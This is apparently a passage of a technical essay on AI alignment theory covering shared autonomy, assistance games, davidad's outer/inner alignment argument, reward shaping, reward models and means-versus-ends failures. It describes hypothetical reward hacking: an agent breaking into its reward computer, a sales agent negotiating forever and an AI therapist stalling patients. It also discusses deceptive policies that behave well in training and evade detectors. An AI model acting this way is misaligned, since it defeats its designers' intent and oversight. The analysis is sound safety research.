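*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) presents BRACE, a system that weakens the separation between prediction and action. A person steers a cursor or a robot arm towards one of several targets. An estimator assigns a probability to each target, and a controller decides how much to blend the person's input with that of an automated expert. After some preliminary training, both the estimator and the controller are adjusted according to the success of the whole system.

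The system succeeded in 81.5 per cent of trials when its estimator was trained on 1,968 recorded movements and then frozen, and in 90.7 per cent when both parts learned together from scratch. Training the estimator alone first and then both parts together worked best, at 94.9 per cent. In a study with twelve people, BRACE reached 98.3 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent for the best alternative method and 72.1 per cent without help.

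These results are consistent with the general rule that a planner needs only the correct belief state, because BRACE's estimator uses a simplified formula for how people steer and its beliefs are therefore only approximate. Likewise, the best control gain for the thermostat without a filter depended on the thermometer. Farhadi and colleagues report that the frozen estimator could be well calibrated and still cause help at the wrong moments. An estimator is well calibrated if the targets to which it gives 70 per cent turn out to be right about 70 per cent of the time. This is a weak requirement, since an estimator that always gave three equally common targets one third each would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart.

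They also offer a theorem for the advantage of integrated training, but its formula gives the loss from not knowing the target when the controller makes the best use of its beliefs. Suppose the ideal amount of help is 0.8 for a target with probability 0.75 and 0.2 for the other, and the loss is the squared error. The best compromise is 0.65, and the formula gives its average loss, 0.0675. Helping as if the likelier target were certain has an average loss of 0.09, so the advantage of the compromise is 0.0225. A separately trained estimator could provide the same probabilities, so the theorem supports using the whole belief, but only the experiment supports training the two parts together.

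Joint training also makes the system harder to test. Once the estimator has been trained on the controller's success, its probabilities partly serve to steer the controller, so a person inspecting them can no longer treat them as the system's best estimate of what the user wants.

### What the two sides can learn without a shared plan

All these systems either assume that the human follows a known pattern or let a coordinator choose both policies. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask how well the two players can do if they have to reach an understanding as they play. In each of T rounds, the human sees a preference and acts, and the assistant sees only that action before responding. Both then observe the reward. The preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to the players' actions.

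With just 20 preferences and ten actions on each side, there are 10^30 possible policy pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues make the search manageable by treating each human action, together with the assistant's response, as an item on a menu from which the human chooses. Adding an item helps less when the menu is already long, and efficient algorithms for problems with such diminishing returns can guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best value. Together, their two learning algorithms approach at least that fraction of what the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in general, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

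Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the total shortfall from the 63 per cent mark over T rounds grows as T^(3/4). Over 10,000 rounds that is 1,000, or 0.1 per round. If the human and the assistant agree beforehand on a code in which a sequence of human actions encodes a new policy for the assistant, the shortfall grows only as √T, which is 100 over the same number of rounds, or 0.01 per round. Whether they can reach this rate without a code is an open question.

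The proof allows the two algorithms to be designed separately, provided the human's rarely changes its plan and the assistant's adapts quickly when the plan does change. Any assistant algorithm that adapts at the best possible rate works, and it needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it receives. Knowing the rewards is still a demanding requirement, because in most real tasks nobody can tell the assistant the true reward after every action.

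### If the model of the human is wrong

Joint design is often criticised for depending on a correct model of the human, but two-phase learning needs one too, because a robot can't infer a reward function from behaviour without an assumption about how people choose. In joint design, however, the robot expects to be taught and draws stronger conclusions from each action, so its errors can be larger. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a case in which the human's actions serve purely as a code for what she has learned. The pair can learn as fast as possible if the robot decodes the actions correctly, but the robot can perform arbitrarily badly if it uses the wrong code.

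The blocks show the trade-off in numbers. Let b be 0.2, and compare people who place blocks as if they were alone with people who teach:

| Robot | Correct shape if people act as if alone | Correct shape if people teach |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that people act as if alone | 80% | 80% |
| Expects to be taught | 60% | 100% |

Among people who want the tall shape and aren't teaching, half begin at the side, and the second robot misinterprets all of them. It does better on average than the first robot only if more than half of all people teach.

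Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that average accuracy is not all that matters. The first robot gets its 80 per cent by always building the tall shape, whatever the person does. The second robot responds to her, so she can get either shape even if its model of her is wrong. This is a good argument for a machine that people use repeatedly, because someone who gets the wrong shape once can learn to start on top. The argument is weaker for a first-time user, or for a task in which the first mistake is serious.

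Some errors in the model are harder to fix by practice. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) points out that methods for inferring preferences usually assume people choose nearly optimally, an assumption that fails when people are still finding out what they like. Someone who orders an unfamiliar dish may be trying it out, and a robot that takes the order as proof of a preference will keep serving it. The robot's list of possible goals may also leave out something people care about. Hadfield-Menell shows that a robot whose list is incomplete in this way can keep taking the wrong action occasionally, however long it observes.

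Laidlaw and colleagues addressed the problem by testing eight models of the human builder against recordings of five people building houses. After three minutes, the real builders had completed about 25 per cent of a house. Two models that assumed people build almost optimally had completed 79 and 82 per cent, while models that only imitated the recordings had completed 8 to 10 per cent. Models that combined imitation with planning had completed 25 or 26 per cent, and one of them was used to train the assistant that later helped real people. An approximate model was good enough in that game, where the builders could see the finished house as a transparent blueprint and so did not need to work out what they wanted.

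## Whether outer and inner alignment add up to alignment

The assistants in the previous section had to work out a goal that a person already had in mind. Designers who train large neural networks more often write down an objective themselves. They justify splitting alignment into an outer and an inner problem by arguing that solving both is enough to align the system.

The clearest formal version comes from davidad (David Dalrymple) in *Reframing inner alignment* (2022), which credits the division to fellow alignment researcher John Wentworth. Davidad replaces outer alignment with *reward specification*, the question of whether the designers are optimising for the right thing, and inner alignment with *adequate policy learning*, the question of whether they have optimised for it enough.

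### The argument

Let J be a function that gives every policy π a score, and let J* be the highest score any policy can get. The argument has two premises:

1. Every policy with J* − J(π) < ε is safe.
2. Training produces a policy with J* − J(π) < ε with probability greater than p.

By the first premise, every policy within ε of the best is safe, so whenever training produces one of these policies, it produces a safe policy. It follows that training produces a safe policy with probability greater than p. This argument is valid for any J, ε and training method.

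Adding the probabilities that each premise is false gives an upper bound on the chance of failure. If designers think there is a 5 per cent chance that the first premise is false, and training misses the target 3 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of these failures occurs is at most 8 per cent. This holds even if the two failures have a common cause.

An earlier version had three parts. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, argued that outer and inner alignment together give "intent alignment", meaning roughly that the agent would do nothing terrible if it pursued its own objective perfectly. A third condition had to ensure that the agent pursues this objective competently in unfamiliar situations. davidad's second premise also covers competence, because it concerns how well the policy scores rather than what the agent is trying to do. He imagines a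 well-meaning AI that removes the oxygen from the atmosphere because it forgot that people need it.

### One tolerance for both halves

Both premises use the same ε. If one team proves that policies within 0.001 of the best are safe, and another team gets training to within 0.01, the argument doesn't show that the trained policy is safe. The teams also have to agree on J before choosing ε, because multiplying J by 100 makes every shortfall 100 times as large.

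Many statements of the outer problem set ε to zero. Hubinger's definition of outer alignment concerns models that perform optimally, and Leike and colleagues' existence proof covers only optimal policies. Demski (2021), in *Refactoring Alignment (attempt #2)*, objects that training is unlikely to find the best policy, so an objective is not good enough if some policies that score almost as well as the best one are badly misaligned.

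How bad such a policy can be depends on J. For example, suppose J is the average over all situations of a score between 0 and 1, and the best policy scores 1 everywhere. A policy within 0.001 of the best can then fail completely in almost one situation in a thousand. Over a thousand independent situations, the chance of at least one complete failure is up to 63 per cent. That risk might be acceptable for a household thermostat, but it would be far too high for a system whose first failure is irreversible.

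Designers could change J so that a catastrophe lowers the score by 1,000 instead of 1. A shortfall below 0.001 then limits catastrophes to one situation in a million. This makes the first premise easier to defend but the second harder to establish. A tester needs about 3,000 trials without an event to be 95 per cent confident, from tests alone, that it happens in fewer than one case in a thousand, and about 3 million trials to be as confident that it happens in fewer than one in a million.

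J could instead be a policy's worst score in any situation, an option davidad allows. A rare failure then lowers J as much as a common one. But if no policy can do well in some situation, such as a power cut for a thermostat, all policies have the same worst score and J can't be used to choose between them.

### What J has to contain

J has to score behaviour in every situation, including those absent from training. Otherwise a policy could behave perfectly in the situations J covers and disastrously in the rest, and the first premise would be false. Ordinary training only estimates such a J, by averaging scores over a finite sample.

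Stating J in full settles some arguments about whether outer or inner alignment has failed. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* describes a hypothetical AI trained to answer questions that kidnaps people and forces them to ask easy ones. If the objective covers only the quality of answers, one can say either that it should have penalised kidnapping or that the AI generalised badly from a good objective. If J covers all situations, the failure is one of inner alignment when J penalises kidnapping and of outer alignment when it doesn't.

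In the comments on davidad's post, Erik Jenner pointed out that this moves most of what people call inner alignment into the specification. J would have to give a low score to a network that behaves well in training while planning to misbehave later. davidad replied that J needs no special detector for deception, because a dangerous deceptive policy must do something bad in some possible history, and J only has to score that event as bad. He also separated defining J, which is all the first half requires, from computing it. The second half requires proven bounds on the score of a real policy, which he expects to be very hard to compute.

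To score a policy before anyone runs it, J must include a model of the world that gives the probability of each possible history. This rules out the common approach in which a network learns directly from rewards without any model. Neural networks could still choose the actions, estimate the scores or even predict the world. But if a network predicts the world, designers have to find out which of its internal variables represent the things they care about before they can write J in terms of them.

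Jenner then raised the harder problem that a model accurate enough for most purposes might still differ from reality in some way an AI can notice. A policy could behave well in every history possible in the model, but destroy the world once it sees a sign that it is outside the model. Jenner thought that defining the environment precisely enough to prevent this was "hopelessly intractable". davidad agreed that this was a real weakness, but thought it more natural to align a predictive model with reality than to align an AI with human values. He also conjectured that a model error of 1 per cent, measured as total variation distance, could cause only about a 1 per cent chance of this kind of failure.

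### Testing the 1 per cent conjecture

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Take a fixed policy, and suppose that the model's distribution over whole histories is at a distance δ from the real one. A disaster is one such event, so

real probability of disaster ≤ probability in the model + δ

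The conjecture is therefore true for a fixed policy. It also covers Jenner's example, because seeing a sign that never occurs in the model is also an event, so its real probability is at most δ.

However, a distance of 1 per cent is much more demanding than "99 per cent accurate" suggests. A model could predict the temperature of a house perfectly but omit the time stamp that real thermometer readings carry. Every real history would then be impossible in the model, so the distance would be 1 and the bound would be useless. Small errors also accumulate. If the model is off by 1 per cent in each hour, the distance over a day can reach 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21 per cent.

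Training chooses the policy in davidad's argument for its high score in the model, so the policy is not fixed in advance. Suppose a thermostat has a boost setting that its old policy used on one day in a hundred. In the model, boost heats the house quickly and cheaply, but in reality it bursts the boiler. Under the old policy, the model and reality differ on 1 per cent of days, so the distance between them for a day's history is 0.01. A policy optimised against the model uses boost every day. The chance that this policy bursts the boiler is zero in the model and 100 per cent in reality.

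In general, if the new policy makes no history more than c times as likely as the old one did, the distance grows by at most a factor of c. Here c is 100. The conjecture still holds after optimisation if the distance is at most 1 per cent under every policy that training could choose. But selecting for high scores favours policies that the model scores too highly, so designers should expect the real risk to be closer to the limit than for a randomly chosen policy.

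| What is known about the model | Most that model error can add to the risk of disaster in a day |
|---|---|
| 1% distance over the day, for the policy in use | 1 percentage point |
| 1% distance over the day for an old policy, and a new policy optimised against the model | 100 percentage points |
| 1% distance over the day, for every policy | 1 percentage point |
| 1% distance in each hour, for every state and action | 21 percentage points |

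Model error can add to the tolerance ε. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and δ holds for every policy, the model can overrate the chosen policy by up to δ and underrate the policy that is actually best by up to δ. A policy within ε of the best in the model is therefore within ε + 2δ of the best in reality. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.021, of which 0.02 comes from model error, so the learning team gains little by reducing ε further.

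davidad suggests judging each policy by its worst result across a set of models. The relevant error is then roughly the distance from reality to the nearest model in the set. If the set included one model in which boost bursts the boiler, training would avoid that setting. But a large set also makes the agent timid, because almost any useful action leads to disaster in some model.

### Proofs and imperfect detectors

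davidad lists several ways to establish the second premise, including certificates for individual policies, regret bounds, and model checking, in which a program verifies that a formal model of a system has a required property. Proofs are especially valuable when designers can retrain after a failure. Suppose that one trained policy in ten is adequate, and that a test passes all the adequate policies and one in a hundred of the others. About 8 per cent of the policies that pass are then inadequate. If designers deploy a policy only after a program has checked a proof about it, a bad training run wastes time but does no other harm. davidad accordingly wants AI to speed up the search for proofs without being able to affect their correctness.

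Safeguarded AI, a programme that davidad later led at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, used this form of argument. Its original plan combined a world model, a safety specification, and a proof that the chance of violating the specification in the model stays below a stated limit. That limit serves as ε, and nobody needs to know the best possible score. But the proof applies only to the model. If the proven limit is one in a million and the model is 1 per cent away from reality, the plan can guarantee only that the chance of a violation in the real world stays below about 1 per cent.

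davidad is sceptical of a popular alternative, which is to look inside a network for signs of a hidden goal and steer training away from them. Two networks can behave identically and be built differently, so training may find a form of the same bad policy that the detector misses. Jenner replied that the detector need not be perfect. It only has to make deceptive policies hard enough to find that training settles on an honest one first. This could well work, but it gives no guarantee. Jenner's optimism comes from cases in which people don't need one, and davidad's from unusual confidence in formal verification.

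### When progress on one half makes things worse

The two premises cover only the case where both halves meet their conditions, so they don't imply that getting closer to either condition makes a system safer.

Suppose an agent chooses plans by predicting how much reward they will bring. It predicts 9 for its assigned task, which would actually bring 10, and −5 for breaking into the computer that records its rewards, which would actually bring 1,000. Because of the second error, the agent does its assigned task. A training update that corrects both predictions brings the agent closer to pursuing its reward, so it improves inner alignment by the usual definition, but it also leads the agent to break into the computer.

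Designers who want to avoid that update have to ask whether it brings the agent closer to what they intended, which they can't learn by comparing the agent with its reward. Tools that make an agent's plans readable may help because they let designers compare the agent's aims directly with their own intentions, which covers both outer and inner alignment.

The example doesn't refute davidad's argument, because the argument's first premise is false in this case. A J that scored events in the world, rather than the number on the computer, would give the break-in a low score. But any laboratory still improving its objective is in the same position, so it can't assume that better optimisation is progress.

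Either half can cause this problem. Suppose a household wants its room at 20 degrees and sets the target to 21 because the heater stops one degree short. Repairing only the heater would warm the room to 21, and correcting only the target would cool it to 19. Either change alone makes the room worse, while making both keeps it at 20.

Partial progress does improve a worst-case bound under a stronger assumption, that J differs from the designers' true valuation by at most η for every policy. The calculation for model error then shows that a policy within ε of the best on J is within ε + 2η of the best on the true valuation, so reducing either error lowers the bound. The actual result can still get worse while staying within the bound, and η has to cover even the strange policies that an optimiser may find.

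### An objective that does not express the goal

Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, argues that designers don't need an objective of this kind. A loss function shapes a network during training, and it doesn't have to express the goal designers want the network to have, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue it shapes. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. A dog that maximised treats under that rule might never stand up, but the treats are still useful because they make the next step easier to teach.

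Turner also thinks the two-step plan creates a problem that other plans might avoid. An AI that wants high marks from an evaluator has a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator, and some of the enormous number of possible plans will do so. An AI that wants to make diamonds has no such reason, because fooling an evaluator wouldn't help it make them. His best evidence is that people's values don't match their reward circuitry. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximising reward, so a learning process can produce values people admire without inner alignment to its reward signal.

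Part of this criticism doesn't apply to davidad's version, because the second premise doesn't require an agent to care about J. An agent that loves making diamonds satisfies it, provided that J scores diamonds in the world and the agent makes nearly as many as possible. Turner's objection to the first premise is stronger. In the comments on davidad's post, he said it was extremely probable that some policies exploit flaws in J to do harm while scoring well. davidad agreed that this was true of most choices of J and correctly classed it as an outer alignment problem, but that doesn't make the problem any easier.

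If the loss function doesn't define the goals a trained AI should have, designers need another way to predict which goals it will learn. Turner accepts this, and regards controlling how an AI generalises from its training as the main unsolved problem. The human example shows that such a process can work, though nobody designed it and it doesn't work reliably. Turner's approach removes the need for a perfect evaluator, but so far it has no counterpart to davidad's theorem.

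### How each half draws in the other

Another criticism is that the two-step plan, though valid, does not divide the work into separate problems. To solve the outer problem completely, designers need a training process that accounts for how the AI will behave beyond its training data, which is usually treated as an inner question. The inner problem is completely solved only if the AI responds to what the designers meant by their rewards as well as to the reward values, and that is usually treated as an outer question.

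davidad's J is a good example of the first half of this criticism, because it has to cover every situation and include a model of the world. Wentworth (2020), in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, goes further. He claims that if the optimisation succeeds, a failure to generalise from training to deployment is always an outer failure. On that view, the inner half shrinks to optimising well.

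The other way to make outer alignment manageable is to require less of the objective. A comment on *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* suggests that the objective only has to be safe for the AI that designers train, given its abilities. This is much easier, and it lets designers use the AI to help with oversight. But the specification team then needs to know what the learning team will build, and has to recheck its work whenever the AI becomes more capable.

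A commenter on Demski's post suggests judging a division by whether each subproblem involves only one or a few parts of the system. Ideally, outer alignment would depend only on the training objective, and inner alignment only on the network and the training algorithm. The split does poorly by this test. Demski replied that subproblems can be useful even if their solutions don't fit together, because solving one may suggest how to solve the whole. This is a good reason to study the two problems separately, but it doesn't justify building their solutions that way.

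### Dividing by cases

Researchers can also divide alignment by situation. Each part then contains a complete system, so the division doesn't separate the system's objective, training and behaviour, which interact. If designers have one method that works when the stakes are low and another that works when they are high, they can handle any situation they classify correctly.

*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines the easier case. Stakes are low if a few decisions cannot matter much, so that people can notice mistakes and retrain the AI before anything irreversible happens. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause, k the number of decisions the AI makes before training on new data can take effect, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the loss, compared with an aligned AI, within a constant times ρ·k·√T.

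If we ignore the constant and set ρ = 1 and k = 1, the limit over 10,000 decisions is 100, or 0.01 per decision. If retraining takes 100 decisions to have an effect, the limit is 10,000. The AI could not lose more than that even by making every decision as badly as possible, so the guarantee is useful only when people can correct mistakes quickly.

To derive the limit, Christiano measures each decision by the value that would follow if the AI were aligned from then on, so the total loss is the sum of the losses from individual decisions. A standard result in online learning limits this sum if the designers have a perfect objective and the loss function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). The loss functions of neural networks are not convex, and Christiano gives only informal reasons to expect a similar limit for them. If he is right, a good objective is nearly all that designers need when the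 stakes are low, because continued training corrects an agent that generalises badly.

Christiano warns that even when the stakes of each decision are low, many small changes that people don't understand could add up to a great loss if the objective is poor. He also had no precise definition of the high-stakes case, handling catastrophes. Using a different method for each case also requires sorting decisions by their stakes, and the sorting can go wrong. If one decision in a thousand is high-stakes and the sorting misses one in a hundred of those, an AI that makes a million decisions will handle about ten high-stakes ones with the wrong method. If switching on a sufficiently capable AI is already a catastrophic risk, there may be no low-stakes decisions at all.

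### Sufficient but not necessary

These criticisms concern whether anyone can satisfy davidad's two premises, whether separate teams could do so, and whether other plans are better. His conclusion still follows from the premises. davidad himself calls the division unnecessary and only one possible way to break up the problem. He is more critical of inner alignment in the usual sense, which means that the network contains an optimiser for the training objective, or at least no optimiser for anything else. A computer copy of a reliably ethical person could be safe even though it would contain many optimisers for other things.

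Others who helped to establish the terms agree that the split is optional. Hubinger wrote in 2020 that solving the subproblems would solve the larger problem, but that solving the larger problem would not necessarily require solving them. In a later passage that Turner quotes, he said the biggest mistake in the terminology was the presumption that there is one right way to build an aligned model. Christiano, in an interview quoted in the same essay, mostly reserves the terms for one kind of strategy. Demski's diagram shows two alternative routes, one through an agent with the right goals and the other through an agent that generalises well, whether or not it has anything that could be called a goal.

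## How the best stated goal depends on the agent that pursues it

davidad's argument asks training to come close to the best possible score on a given objective. Agents that plan only a few steps ahead, run out of training time or examine too few options fall well short of that. They may do better with a stated goal that differs from the real one, like the heater that needed a target of 21 degrees to reach 20. Agents that do come close to the best score cause the opposite trouble, since they can find errors in the stated goal that a weaker agent would never reach.

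### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

An agent that earns a reward only at the end of a long task may never succeed by chance, so designers often add small rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. These added rewards can teach the agent the wrong behavior. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent steering a bicycle earned a reward for moving closer to its destination. The agent learned to circle the destination, earning more reward on each approach, and never arrived.

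In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a kind of shaping that can't have this effect. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, known as its potential. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Over T steps the additions sum to

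[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potentials are bounded, the term γ^T·Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no policy can change the starting state. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and every other policy keeps its regret. For the bicycle, riding away would cost about as much as riding closer had earned. (If the task has a fixed last step, the designer has to set the potential to zero there.)

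This result means that goal specification and goal pursuit can be designed separately. One team can write the reward, and a second can add any potential that helps its agent learn, without consulting the first team or changing which policy is best.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The proof sums rewards over the whole future. If an agent counts only the next h rewards, the potential of the last state stays in the sum, and the agent acts as if Φ were the value of the state it reaches after h steps. A potential that makes no difference to an ideal agent can therefore change what a short-sighted agent does.

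Suppose a thermostat has an exact thermometer, the room has no draughts, and heat is expensive. The penalty for each hour is (x + u)² + 10u², where x is the room's departure from the target temperature and u is the change the thermostat makes. The room starts 2 degrees too cold. A thermostat that plans for all later hours corrects 27 per cent of the departure each hour, for a total penalty of 10.81. One that considers only the current hour corrects 9 per cent, because it ignores the later discomfort that heating now would prevent, and its total penalty is 20.95.

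The designer could overstate the household's discomfort by raising its weight from 1 to 3.70. The short-sighted thermostat would then correct 27 per cent an hour, which is exactly right. But the far-sighted one, given the same goal, would correct 45 per cent an hour, which would waste heat.

Shaping with the potential Φ = −2.70·x² improves the short-sighted thermostat's choices without worsening the far-sighted one's. It adds the same extra penalty for the temperature at the end of the hour, and a bonus of 2.70·x² for the temperature at the start. The short-sighted thermostat can't change the starting temperature, so the bonus doesn't affect its choice. For the far-sighted thermostat, each hour's bonus cancels the previous hour's extra penalty.

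| Stated goal | True cost, planning one hour ahead | True cost, planning for all hours |
|---|---|---|
| The real one | 20.95 | 10.81 |
| Discomfort weighted 3.70 | 10.81 | 13.37 |
| The real one plus shaping | 10.81 | 10.81 |

In 2010, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg named the general question the *optimal reward problem*. The designer has a measure of success and a particular agent, and looks for the reward function that makes this agent do best by that measure. For an ideal agent, the measure itself is always a solution. Singh and his co-authors found that an agent with a short planning horizon can do better with a different reward. Biologists use similar reasoning to explain why animals seem to have built-in desires for food and play, which contribute to reproduction only indirectly.

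The value 2.70 in the last row of the table comes from the backward calculation that solves the whole control problem, so that row doesn't show that the goal can be designed separately. A designer who can do that calculation could have written down the best policy instead. A rough guess is more realistic. With 1 in place of 2.70, the short-sighted thermostat's cost still falls from 20.95 to 12.73, and the far-sighted thermostat is again unaffected.

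### Reward models as teachers

Language models have a different limitation, because they learn gradually and with a limited amount of training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback follows the same two steps as Leike and colleagues' plan, with a reward model trained on people's comparisons of replies. Benchmarks usually measure a reward model's accuracy, the share of reply pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the most accurate reward model is not necessarily the best one to train with.

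The reason lies in how the training works. In the simplest case, each update pushes up a reply in proportion to

(probability of the reply) × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a language model answers a question with a good reply half the time, a mediocre one half the time, and gibberish once in a million. One reward model gives these replies 1, 0.99 and −1, which ranks all three pairs correctly. The push towards the good reply is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.5 × 0.005, or 0.0025. A second reward model gives the replies 1, −1 and −1. It ranks only two of the three pairs correctly, because it gives mediocre replies and gibberish the same reward, but its push is 0.5, two hundred times as strong. Stretching the scale would not help the first model, since both models already use the full range from −1 to 1. Its push is weak because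 it uses almost all of that range to separate gibberish, which hardly ever occurs, from the other two replies.

Razin and colleagues measure this with *reward variance*, the variance of the reward across the language model's current replies. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times as long. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

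Two more theorems apply to a simplified language model that has a separate adjustable number for every possible reply. The first shows that, for any starting model, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, while one that gets nearly every comparison wrong can produce it quickly. The inaccurate one is fast because it gives a very high reward to one good reply that the language model already produces fairly often. The second theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the language model. If one rewards only a good reply in English and the other only a good reply in French, a model that almost never writes French can learn quickly from the English one and hardly at all from the French one.

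Razin and colleagues tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five other reward models on its rankings, using different mixtures of replies. They also made a compressed version of the true reward that kept every ranking but reduced the differences between the replies' scores.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own replies | Accuracy on other replies |
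|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the language model's own replies | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned only from other replies | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| The true reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| The true reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one learned reward model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. This advantage was temporary, because with enough training on a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could begin to fall. After one pass, improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy, though these figures come from only a handful of reward models.

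The best reward also depends on how a system uses it. Suppose the system generates many replies and shows the user the one with the highest score, without training the language model any further. Then only the ranking of the replies matters, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. The compressed reward, which was a poor choice for training, would be as good as the true one.

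In experiments with four public reward models and several language models, the reward model that led to the greatest true improvement varied from one language model to another, in agreement with the theory. This counts against Leike and colleagues' hope of pairing a more capable agent with an existing reward model, because the new agent may learn almost nothing from a reward model that suited the old one.

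### When the means displace the end

A reward that looks helpful can be dangerous to give a capable agent, because the agent will maximise it. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) illustrates this with a three-state example he developed with Marklund and Infanger. We can picture the agent as an AI sales agent. On most days it looks for customers, which earns nothing but has a 1 per cent chance each day of leading to a negotiation. A day of negotiating costs 1, after which the agent can either sign a contract worth 100 and start looking again, or negotiate for another day.

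Looking and then signing as soon as possible takes 102 days per contract on average and earns 99, or 0.97 a day. Negotiating forever earns −1 a day, the worst possible average.

Now suppose the designer tries to encourage negotiations by stating a reward of 5 for each day of them, a twentieth of the reward for a contract. An agent that signs promptly collects 105 every 102 days, or 1.03 a day, while an agent that never signs collects 5 a day. A capable optimiser therefore negotiates with its first customer indefinitely. The same happens with any stated daily reward above 0.99, which is less than a hundredth of the reward for a contract.

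A less capable agent that looks only a day ahead would have done well with the same stated reward. Given the true reward, it never looks for customers, because looking can bring only the cost of a negotiation by tomorrow, and so it averages 0 a day. If the stated reward gives it 5 for negotiating, it has a reason to look. Once it is negotiating, it signs, because 100 tomorrow is more than 5, and it earns the full 0.97 a day. The far-sighted agent does as badly as possible with this stated reward.

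Marklund and colleagues say the designer's error is to confuse reward with *value*, the future reward expected from a state under the best policy, relative to the long-run average. In the sales example, a day of negotiating has a value 97.1 higher than a day of looking, although its reward is lower. If the stated reward is a blend of the two, a little over 2 per cent of value is enough to ruin the result. In linear control, small errors in the model of the system usually reduce performance very little, but here a small error in the goal leads the agent to the worst policy instead of the best. Marklund and colleagues prove that any positive share of value, however small, causes this failure if contracts are rare enough and valuable enough.

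They trace the problem to two features of the environment. The end has to be something the agent can't reach often, and the means has to be easy to repeat while earning much less than the average. If the sales agent could sign a contract every day, it would have no reason to prolong negotiations. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general version for future work. The two features are common, though. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human judgements climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who practise resisting a compulsion for longer and longer periods. A cured patient leaves and earns the therapist nothing more, so a therapist rewarded for each short success might never move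 on to longer ones.

Learning the reward from people's choices makes this mistake likely. Someone who compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour will naturally prefer the clip that ends in a promising position, but the standard method assumes that she compares only the rewards earned within the clips. If each clip shows a single step and she judges it by its rewards plus the value of where it ends, the method learns the value function, up to a constant, given enough varied comparisons. The learned reward would then be 97.1 higher for a day of negotiating than for a day of looking, and only 99.0 higher for a contract than for a day of looking, so an agent that never signs would lose almost nothing under the learned reward.

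Designers can avoid the trap by rewarding a rise in value instead of a high value. In the sales example, they could add 6 to the reward when a negotiation begins and subtract 6 when it ends. The short-sighted agent still has a reason to look for customers, and the far-sighted agent gains nothing by delaying. This is potential-based shaping again, and it explains a result by Knox and others that Marklund and colleagues cite. The optimal policies stay the same when the reward is an action's *advantage*, which compares its long-run result with that of the best action. But agents did poorly in several test environments when Knox and his co-authors used a learned approximation of the advantage. Van Roy favours changing the model of human choice so that the learning algorithm uses the same comparisons to estimate the reward and the value separately.

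### Errors that grow with the search

Errors in a goal can also be random, unlike the systematic error of confusing a means with an end. Suppose the stated score is the true value plus an independent random error, and the agent picks the option with the highest score. That option will tend to have both a high true value and a large error. The amount of each depends on the shape of the error's distribution, especially its tails, which describe how often very large errors occur.

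Suppose the value and the error both follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. If they add up to 4, each is equally likely to be the larger part, so each is 2 on average. More generally, an option with a score of t has an expected value of t/2, so a harder search always brings some benefit.

Now let the error follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with such heavy tails that an error above 100 occurs about once in 300 draws. A score of 100 then almost certainly results from a huge error, because a normally distributed value practically never comes near 100.

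| Score of the chosen option | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

An agent's strength determines which row applies. With normal error, the best of 300 options usually scores about 4 and is worth about 2. With Cauchy error, the best of 30 typically scores about 10 and is worth 0.2, while the best of 300 scores about 100 and is worth 0.02, so examining ten times as many options reduces the value by 90%.

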